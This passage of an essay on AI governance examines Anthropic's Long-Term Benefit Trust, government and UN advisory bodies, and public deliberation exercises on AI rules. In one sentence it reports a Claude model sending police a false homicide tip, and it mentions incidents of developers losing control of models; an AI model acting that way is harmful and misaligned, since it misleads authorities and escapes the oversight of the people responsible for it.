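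The trust's board seats were already in this position for much of 2026. On 14 April Anthropic announced that the four directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of its board. One of them, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described a board with three trust directors, three others and a vacancy. The trust had thus held a majority for about five weeks, then gone more than four months without filling the seat that would have restored it.

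### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, questioned the trust's power in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. The agreement that governs the trust was secret. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

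The designers' article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders can agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can act alone, a power Anthropic calls a "failsafe". The required supermajority rises over time because the designers expected stronger commitments to matter more as the technology became more powerful. Some way to override the trustees is reasonable in an experiment, since five unaccountable people with permanent power could also do harm. But it is hard to judge this one without knowing the percentage required.

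Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware, and some of what he found favoured the trust. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* reports that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required the approval of at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of seven, that is six directors, so any two of the trust's directors could block a change. This rule did not necessarily protect the separate trust agreement. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 likewise had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, and loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

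The designers also wrote that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could enforce the agreement in court. Stein-Perlman worried that this would let investors discipline trustees who cost them money. Someone he consulted told him that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He found this reassuring but had not verified it. Even on this reading, the clause helps stockholders who think the trustees have done too much, but members of the public who think they have done too little have no comparable right.

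The trust receives advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. For share transfers, the charter that Stein-Perlman read gave the trust five calendar days' notice. This is enough time to object, and perhaps to replace a director, but notice doesn't give the trustees a veto.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees get their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On this reading, the managers and staff whose work the trust oversees are the people best placed to overrule it, and outside investors are a smaller threat than Stein-Perlman feared. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain real control only once enough founders have left.

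The trustees do have some power. They can appoint directors whom management might not have picked, and they can remove them. Most of their known decisions are board appointments. They chose Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They also seem to have chosen Chris Liddell, a former White House official, though Anthropic's announcement didn't say so and outsiders inferred it by elimination. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee. None of this shows that the trust has ever made Anthropic delay a model or give up revenue.

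The trust's expertise has also shifted away from AI risk. Two of the original trustees with backgrounds in that field, Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left by the spring of 2024. When only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke remained, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston thought foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented but the danger of losing control of AI less so. Mowshowitz similarly calls the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Stubbs, who joined later, is a scientist who uses AI daily but not an alignment specialist.

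Even a well-drafted trust agreement would not solve the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. If the trustees used their directors to dismiss Amodei, they would face six other founders, thousands of employees with shares and a stock price that reacted within minutes. Anthropic also depends on Google and Amazon for much of its computing power, and rivals would gladly hire its staff. The trustees could more easily win a dispute over one release. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The public has even more reason to ask, because investors would at least share the extra revenue if the release went ahead.

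### Serving a purpose without answering to the public

The trustees owe their duty to a purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, rather than to any group of people. In Pitkin's terms, they can act in the public's interest without resembling the public or having its authorisation. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five individuals.

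Trustees with no shares and good judgement could well choose better directors than investors would. But the company's public purpose is too broad to settle the hard cases. One trustee could want to delay a model because it might escape control, while another could want to release it because it might speed up the search for cancer drugs, and both would be honouring their duty. Choosing between them partly means deciding how much risk other people should bear, and neither trustee has asked those people. If the public thinks the trustees have chosen badly, it can't replace them, because only the trustees can replace one another.

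OpenAI's arrangement gives the public slightly more. Its directors don't answer to voters, but they have made binding promises to elected officials. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that Bonta entered into it "on behalf of the People of the State of California", and Californians elect their attorney general. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, since he can demand explanations and go to court. But California and Delaware contain about 0.5% of the world's population, and their officials may hesitate to restrain companies that bring in so much tax. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, though this did not stop Bonta from suing.

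Both companies could have included the public. A Class T share works the same way whoever holds it, so Anthropic could have given it to a council chosen by lottery, or let such a council elect some of the trustees. The council would then have the same three reliable votes on the board and still need the founders' consent for a fourth.

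## What have government and United Nations advisory bodies on AI changed?

Governments can turn advice into law, so their advisory bodies can have influence that a company's ethics board cannot. A fair test of that influence is whether anyone can trace a body's recommendation to a law, a budget or an institution. The test is imperfect because officials sometimes adopt advice that matches what they already planned to do, but it separates bodies that changed something from those that only published reports.

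### Europe's expert group and its missing red lines

In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. According to slides by Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher who belonged to the group, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 industry members, including those from lobbying associations. They also say the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

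The balance did not improve. Breton (2022), then the EU's internal market commissioner, told the European Parliament that by the end the group had 50 members, with 23 from industry and only six from civil society. He explained that the Commission had needed companies of various types, sizes and sectors. That justifies including companies, but not having almost four times as many members from industry as from civil society. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission also refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

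Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, disguised AI systems, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term. The guidelines that the Commission published in April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refer instead to "tensions" between principles. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, mainly blamed the head of DigitalEurope, who declined to comment.

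Academics, as well as industry, pushed for cuts. One section warned that AI systems might eventually become intelligent enough to escape human direction. The group reduced it to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi (who also joined Google's short-lived council) threatened to withdraw if it stayed.

In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but said they were still the best such text in the world. He also accused industry and politicians of ethics washing to delay or replace regulation. He had some grounds for suspicion, since the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late.

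### How the red lines came back

The delay was shorter than Metzinger feared. In June 2019 the group issued its second report, with 33 recommendations, according to the European Commission. According to ALLAI's summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, they included a ban on mass scoring of individuals, a call to define red lines, and regulation in proportion to risk. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that was a member of the group, complained that the report's overriding aim was to get AI adopted quickly, but it welcomed the proposed ban.

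The Commission had not planned any new AI law when it set up the group. According to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission changed course because the group had identified legal gaps, campaigners demanded mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. Smuha coordinated the group's work at the Commission, so she is not a neutral source, but the dates fit her account. The Commission published a plan for regulation in February 2020 and a draft AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024.

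Much of what industry had removed from the guidelines reappeared in the Act, usually in a weaker form:

| What the workshops wanted to rule out | What the AI Act does |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring citizens | Bans harmful classification of people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Bans real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions |
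| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allows them, but chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act exempts military uses |

Campaigners and members of the European Parliament also wanted these bans, so the group can't take all the credit for them. Its influence on the Act is clearer in its seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", which are human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Act's preamble lists all seven and attributes them to the group. Several became duties for the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These companies must control the quality of their data, keep logs, let people oversee the system and make it robust. Societal and environmental well-being has no equivalent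 among these duties, and the Act leaves it mostly to voluntary codes.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Both dates are more than eight years after the guidelines appeared.

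### A forum without a right to an answer

The Act also created two standing advisory bodies, an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The Advisory Forum is for interest groups. The European Commission says it picked 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. Five public and standards bodies, including the EU's rights and cybersecurity agencies, have permanent seats. Members serve two-year terms and give opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The forum must publish an annual report, but the Act does not oblige the Commission or the Board to reply to its opinions. The forum is at L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

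The EU AI Act requires the membership of its advisory forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, about a fifth, and says this is too few. ECNL, which promotes civic freedoms, is itself a member of the forum. Academics may also count as non-commercial, so the Commission could argue that it has technically complied.

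The forum's late start did more obvious harm, because it left the forum no chance to advise on the AI Omnibus, the biggest change to the AI Act since its adoption. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. In that time, it worked on guidelines for high-risk systems and the EU negotiated the Omnibus. The EU's rights agency reported that the forum would hold its first meeting on 19 June (FRA, 2026).

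### What the EU's scientists can set in motion

The Scientific Panel has 60 experts and focuses on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. National governments insisted on quotas. Each EU country gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU or its close trading partners in the European Free Trade Association.

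Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert in advanced AI. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Commission to look for specialists who had tested frontier models independently of the companies that built them. The Commission's final list of members suggests that the national quotas did less damage than he feared. Malta and Cyprus have one member each, but the panel also includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research.

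The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", which it can send to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert, on their own initiative if they like, with facts and reasons.
2. At least half the panel plus one, or 31 of 60 members, must vote to send it.
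3. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office decides whether to act. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or seek changes to it.
4. If the office decides against all of these, it closes the alert.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it is free to do nothing. The regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed an alert. The rule is stricter when a third of the panel asks the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, because the AI Office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses.

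If the office agrees, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents. The other 57 might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence for it. This protects trade secrets but considerably weakens the panel's judgement.

Even with these limits, the panel has an advantage over OpenAI's well-being advisers and Axon's ethics board, because its warnings go to a named office with a deadline and legal power over the developer. The panel is too new for anyone to trace a decision to its advice, but its agenda shows how much official concern has changed since 2019. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on recursive self-improvement and on incidents in which developers lost control of models, worries that the earlier expert group had left in a footnote.

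### British and American committees

Britain's AI Council, a committee of people from industry, universities and public bodies, began work in 2019. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 recommended a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. The council therefore counts as having changed policy, although ministers can abandon a strategy far more easily than a law. The council was not set up by statute, so the government did not need a vote in Parliament to close it in 2023.

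In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets rules for most groups of outsiders that advise the president or a federal agency. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. The committee must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public and make its papers available, and a federal official must attend. Openness is easier to enforce than balance, because the law doesn't list which viewpoints must be represented, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can decide if a committee is balanced. Groups made up entirely of federal officials are exempt, which probably allows the Super Intelligence Force to meet in private.

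The law also makes committees easy to end. A committee normally expires after two years unless the government renews it, and the president or agency that set it up can abolish it sooner. Congress can protect a committee by creating it in a statute, as it did with the National AI Advisory Committee. A president cannot abolish that committee without Congress, but an administration can leave its seats empty.

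The committee's first 27 members took office in 2022, and in a 2023 report they recommended senior AI leadership in federal agencies. That October, President Biden ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the second Trump administration kept the posts. The committee deserves at most some of the credit, because Trump had already ordered agencies in his first term to name officials responsible for their use of AI.

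The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had more famous members but less lasting effect. Biden had called for it in the same order, and the department named 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen ran large companies, among them Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, researchers, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should do what to keep AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

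On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order. The same day, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, which had existed for less than nine months. Many of the board's members were chief executives who could have carried out its advice, but none of them had to, and despite their prestige the board did not survive the change of president.

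### One United Nations body becomes two

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024, including setting up an international scientific panel and holding a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other interested groups.

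Days after the report appeared, UN members promised a panel and a dialogue on AI in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The diplomats drafting the Compact had been able to read the advisory body's interim report since December 2023. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, as Fudan University notes. Governments weakened the original idea a little by making the dialogue roughly annual and by asking only for options on voluntary financing for a proposed global AI fund.

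Guterres chose the 40 members of the scientific panel from more than 2,600 candidates and submitted the list to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers. The panel can only publish assessments, which under the resolution must exclude military AI and must not prescribe policy.

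The panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. According to the United Nations, the report covers seven areas and describes governments making consequential decisions on rapidly changing and often conflicting evidence. Its main warning, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), is that AI is advancing far faster than governments' capacity to regulate it. The panel's co-chairs, including Bengio, presented the report as a common baseline that any government could use, even if its country builds no frontier AI, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded.

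At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait for further reports before acting, and added that they could no longer say they did not know (United Nations, 2026). The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue, which had no power to adopt binding rules. The meeting's clearest results are that governments had the same scientific report to work from and that they will meet again in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel's next annual report will inform that session.

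The 2023 advisory body did well on the test because governments created two institutions it had asked for, but both can only inform and discuss. After three years, its recommendations have not yet led to a law or budget that affects frontier developers, and the government with the most power over those developers voted against the panel.

### Why some advice lasted

Timing explains much of the difference. The EU's expert group delivered its second report in June 2019. A month later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days, so her officials needed the material the group had just supplied. The UN's advisory body also gave diplomats its advice while they were still drafting. The EU's Advisory Forum has a firmer legal basis than either group had, but the Commission appointed it too late to advise on the Omnibus.

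A statute seems to matter more for a body's survival than for its influence. The expert group shaped a major law without one, but it was a temporary body with two reports to write. A standing council would have to outlast governments that disliked its advice, which neither the AI Council nor the Homeland Security board did.

Advice also had more effect when its recipient could act on it. The expert group advised the institution that drafts EU laws, and the UN's body reported to a secretary-general who could put its ideas before the General Assembly. The Homeland Security framework addressed its advice to cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and public agencies, so no single organisation had to answer for ignoring it.

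Hardly any of the members represented the public, even loosely. No one was elected or chosen by lottery to serve on these bodies. The Homeland Security board included a governor and a mayor, but they had been elected to run Maryland and Seattle. Civil society members speak for a cause or an organisation. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel sign a commitment to act in the public interest, which is representation only in Pitkin's sense of serving people's interests. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity.

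The Advisory Forum had the most room for ordinary residents, with 174 seats to fill. The AI Act excludes nearly all residents by requiring the Commission to choose members with "recognised expertise in the field of AI".

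## What do ordinary people recommend on AI, and does anyone act on it?

Ordinary people have given their views on AI through online votes, deliberative polls and panels chosen by lottery. AI companies sponsored the largest of these. Governments, universities and charities ran the others, usually on a much smaller scale.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023)). Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles for judging which of two answers is better. The two organizations wanted to write a constitution from the public's suggestions and see how a model trained on it would behave.

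For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to help write rules for generative AI. They matched the sample to the US population on age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it on race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out anyone who had never read about the technology or discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

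Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 (or all those available, if fewer) before writing one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted as irrelevant a suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, which they said the model couldn't do. Three years later a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, so that suggestion now looks worth discussing.

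From the 275, the researchers wanted to choose statements that people with different outlooks could all accept. Software split the voters into two groups based on their votes. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. If everyone in one group agreed but only half of the other did, the score was 0.5. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95.

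*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, since either group could block a statement that the other loved, but it does little to protect smaller minorities. If 5% of each group hated a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.9.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic.

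| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, on nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The two models were about equally capable, and the public one was less biased. (Human raters also compared how harmful the models were and found a small difference. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.)

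The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and tended to tell the model what to do rather than what to avoid. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model was more likely to decline questions about political opinions.

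These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model obeys any particular principle. The participants also voted without discussing anything, and never said which principle should take priority when two conflict. The researchers left that choice to the model, although it may be the most important one.

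Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company gave Claude one principle from the public process, which told it to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles in May 2023. The company then went back to writing its own rules. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* notes that a small internal team wrote the constitution published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

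Anthropic could easily have asked more people. In 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. This exercise was far larger than the one in 2023, but participants had less influence because they weren't drafting anything.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, each with at least 500 participants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) said that the experiments would not bind the company, "at least for now".

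OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the lessons learned by ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccine information, and every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each of its sessions, a few people thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Another team asked 500 Americans about divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about abortion. It arranged their answers in a "moral graph", which was meant to identify the wisest values rather than the most popular ones (Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*).

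Two findings make it risky to treat such results as the public's verdict. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists generally rated the models' behavior more favorably. An AI company that recruits online may therefore overestimate how much the public approves of its models.

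In January 2024 OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team that would build public input into its models. Landemore, who had advised the grant programme, says the effort fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

The new team's largest published exercise appeared in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the company's model spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

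That figure compares people with a model's reading of the spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on data about human preferences. So some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the spec.

People disagreed with the model mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's staff turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which an internal review accepted, postponed or rejected. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists some of the outcomes:

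- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of mass political targeting.
- It postponed erotica for adults, which a large share of participants supported, until it had done more work on safeguards.

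OpenAI reversed its decision on erotica two months later, when Sam Altman announced the feature. OpenAI's eight well-being advisers then opposed it unanimously, though the public participants had favoured it. OpenAI had already admitted that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence, the two dangers the advisers raised. Participants might have answered differently if they had heard from the advisers first, which is the best argument for letting people deliberate before they vote.

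OpenAI has since used the same survey for research. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published around 15,000 criteria for good answers, most of which participants wrote. Some contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. Even this detailed record of what the group wanted was a weak guide to what any one member wanted. Scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

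### Meta's forums and the control group

Meta's Community Forums gave people more chance to think. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, talks in small groups and puts questions to experts, then answers the same questionnaire again.

Participants' answers may change between the two questionnaires for reasons other than the discussions, such as a scandal in the news that week, and the OpenAI teams found that opinions can change from day to day. To account for such changes, the organisers recruit a control group, which answers both questionnaires without taking part in the discussions. They subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, a calculation known as difference in differences. If support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants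 and from 50% to 55% in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation would be 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points.

The first forum on generative AI, held in October 2023, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*). They discussed what principles should guide how generative AI deals with its users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) checked whether participants and the control group had started with similar backgrounds and attitudes before comparing how their views changed. The check was needed because people who agree to spend hours discussing AI may differ from people who agree only to fill in a form.

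After deliberating, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact. Most participants would also let chatbots remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users knew. These headline results give only participants' final views, so they don't by themselves show that deliberation changed anyone's mind. Some of the OpenAI teams reported a clearer shift, with participants becoming more likely to think the public could help guide AI after deliberating.

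Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) records that participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and interact with users. The 887 participants came from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Community Forums*.

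A control group cannot correct for a slanted briefing or a narrow question. If the materials made chatbots look safer than they are, participants would grow more favourable and the control group would not, so the difference would look like an effect of deliberation. People asked how agents should personalise their service have little opportunity to say that they don't want agents.

It is hard to tell what Meta did with the answers. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presented the forum as a complement to expert advice. Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, told Democracy Technologies before the 2023 results came out that the company was still working out how best to use such input, but that its commitment was "very real". Rose, who has since left Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that people saw many of the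 early efforts to consult the public on AI as "nice to have", which made them easy to keep away from core governance. His criticism is more persuasive because he ran one of these programmes. He still supports the idea and says the forums have grown into a project involving several companies.

### Panels that companies did not run

For Britain's People's Panel on AI, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 people chosen by lottery to public events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel was too small to represent the country and did not attend the summit itself, but after only a few days it made seven recommendations. These included a global body to govern AI, help for workers who have to adapt to it, and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre.

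Belgium's government ran a larger panel in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends and wrote nine messages about AI's place in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the most important European decision on AI.

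In Ireland, a patients' organisation convened a citizens' jury of 24 people from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury called AI a "defining opportunity for Ireland" but wanted strong legislation to make sure the health sector used it ethically. An Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI as one of 85 proposals in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

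The most substantial recent assembly took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The organisers surveyed 734 residents and brought together 40 citizens, who wrote 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). EPFL can publish and argue for these proposals, but only a government could enact them.

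American examples are becoming more common too. Rose mentions a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels describes how California is using Engaged California, a state-run online platform for public deliberation, to ask residents about AI's effects on work. One of the platform's main designers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a former Anthropic trustee and now an executive there, so the company has someone who knows how to run a public deliberation if it decides to hold another.

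Some public discussions of AI have mostly led to calls for further discussion. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from interested groups for a day of discussion, and one result was a request for a citizens' assembly (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) describes the wider field of projects on AI and democracy as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique", which also seems to fit these panels.

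Campaigners are still trying to get citizens included in global discussions about AI. Connected by Data held interviews and workshops in mid-2024 and produced five designs for citizens' assemblies on AI, one of which would review AI summits and scientific reports. It is now the interim secretariat for a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. After the UN's first Global Dialogue met in Geneva, the campaign published recommendations for including a "citizens' track" in the next one (Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI*).

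The independent British panel wanted a global governing body and the independent Irish jury wanted legislation, while participants in the companies' exercises mostly produced rules for chatbots. This is probably because the companies asked only about chatbots. I doubt that Americans care less about regulation than the Irish do.

### What the Habermas Machine did

Deliberation is slow and expensive partly because each small group needs skilled facilitators. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do some of this work. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

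The machine looked for a statement that a small group of people could all support:

1. Each member wrote down an opinion on a question of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predictions in a simulated election.
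4. Members read the winning statement and wrote criticisms of it.
5. The system revised the statement to take account of the criticisms, and members judged the result.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the machine's statements with those by human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views tended to converge after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms rather than just repeating the majority's view. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

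A 56% preference is a narrow win, and the human mediators were other participants, so a trained facilitator might have done better than the machine. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that is well written but false. This would be a serious flaw on a subject like frontier AI, where many participants would know too little to spot the error. The members also exchanged text with a machine and never talked to one another, which may be enough to find wording they can all accept but not to build trust among them.

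In a trial in Camden, London, 41 residents discussed social care online, partly in rooms with sound but no video. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that several said they would have preferred to see each other. Some participants in OpenAI's grant projects were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when it was doing so. The Collective Dialogues team found that people trusted the process when humans did certain steps themselves, such as choosing among clauses the AI had drafted or taking a final vote.

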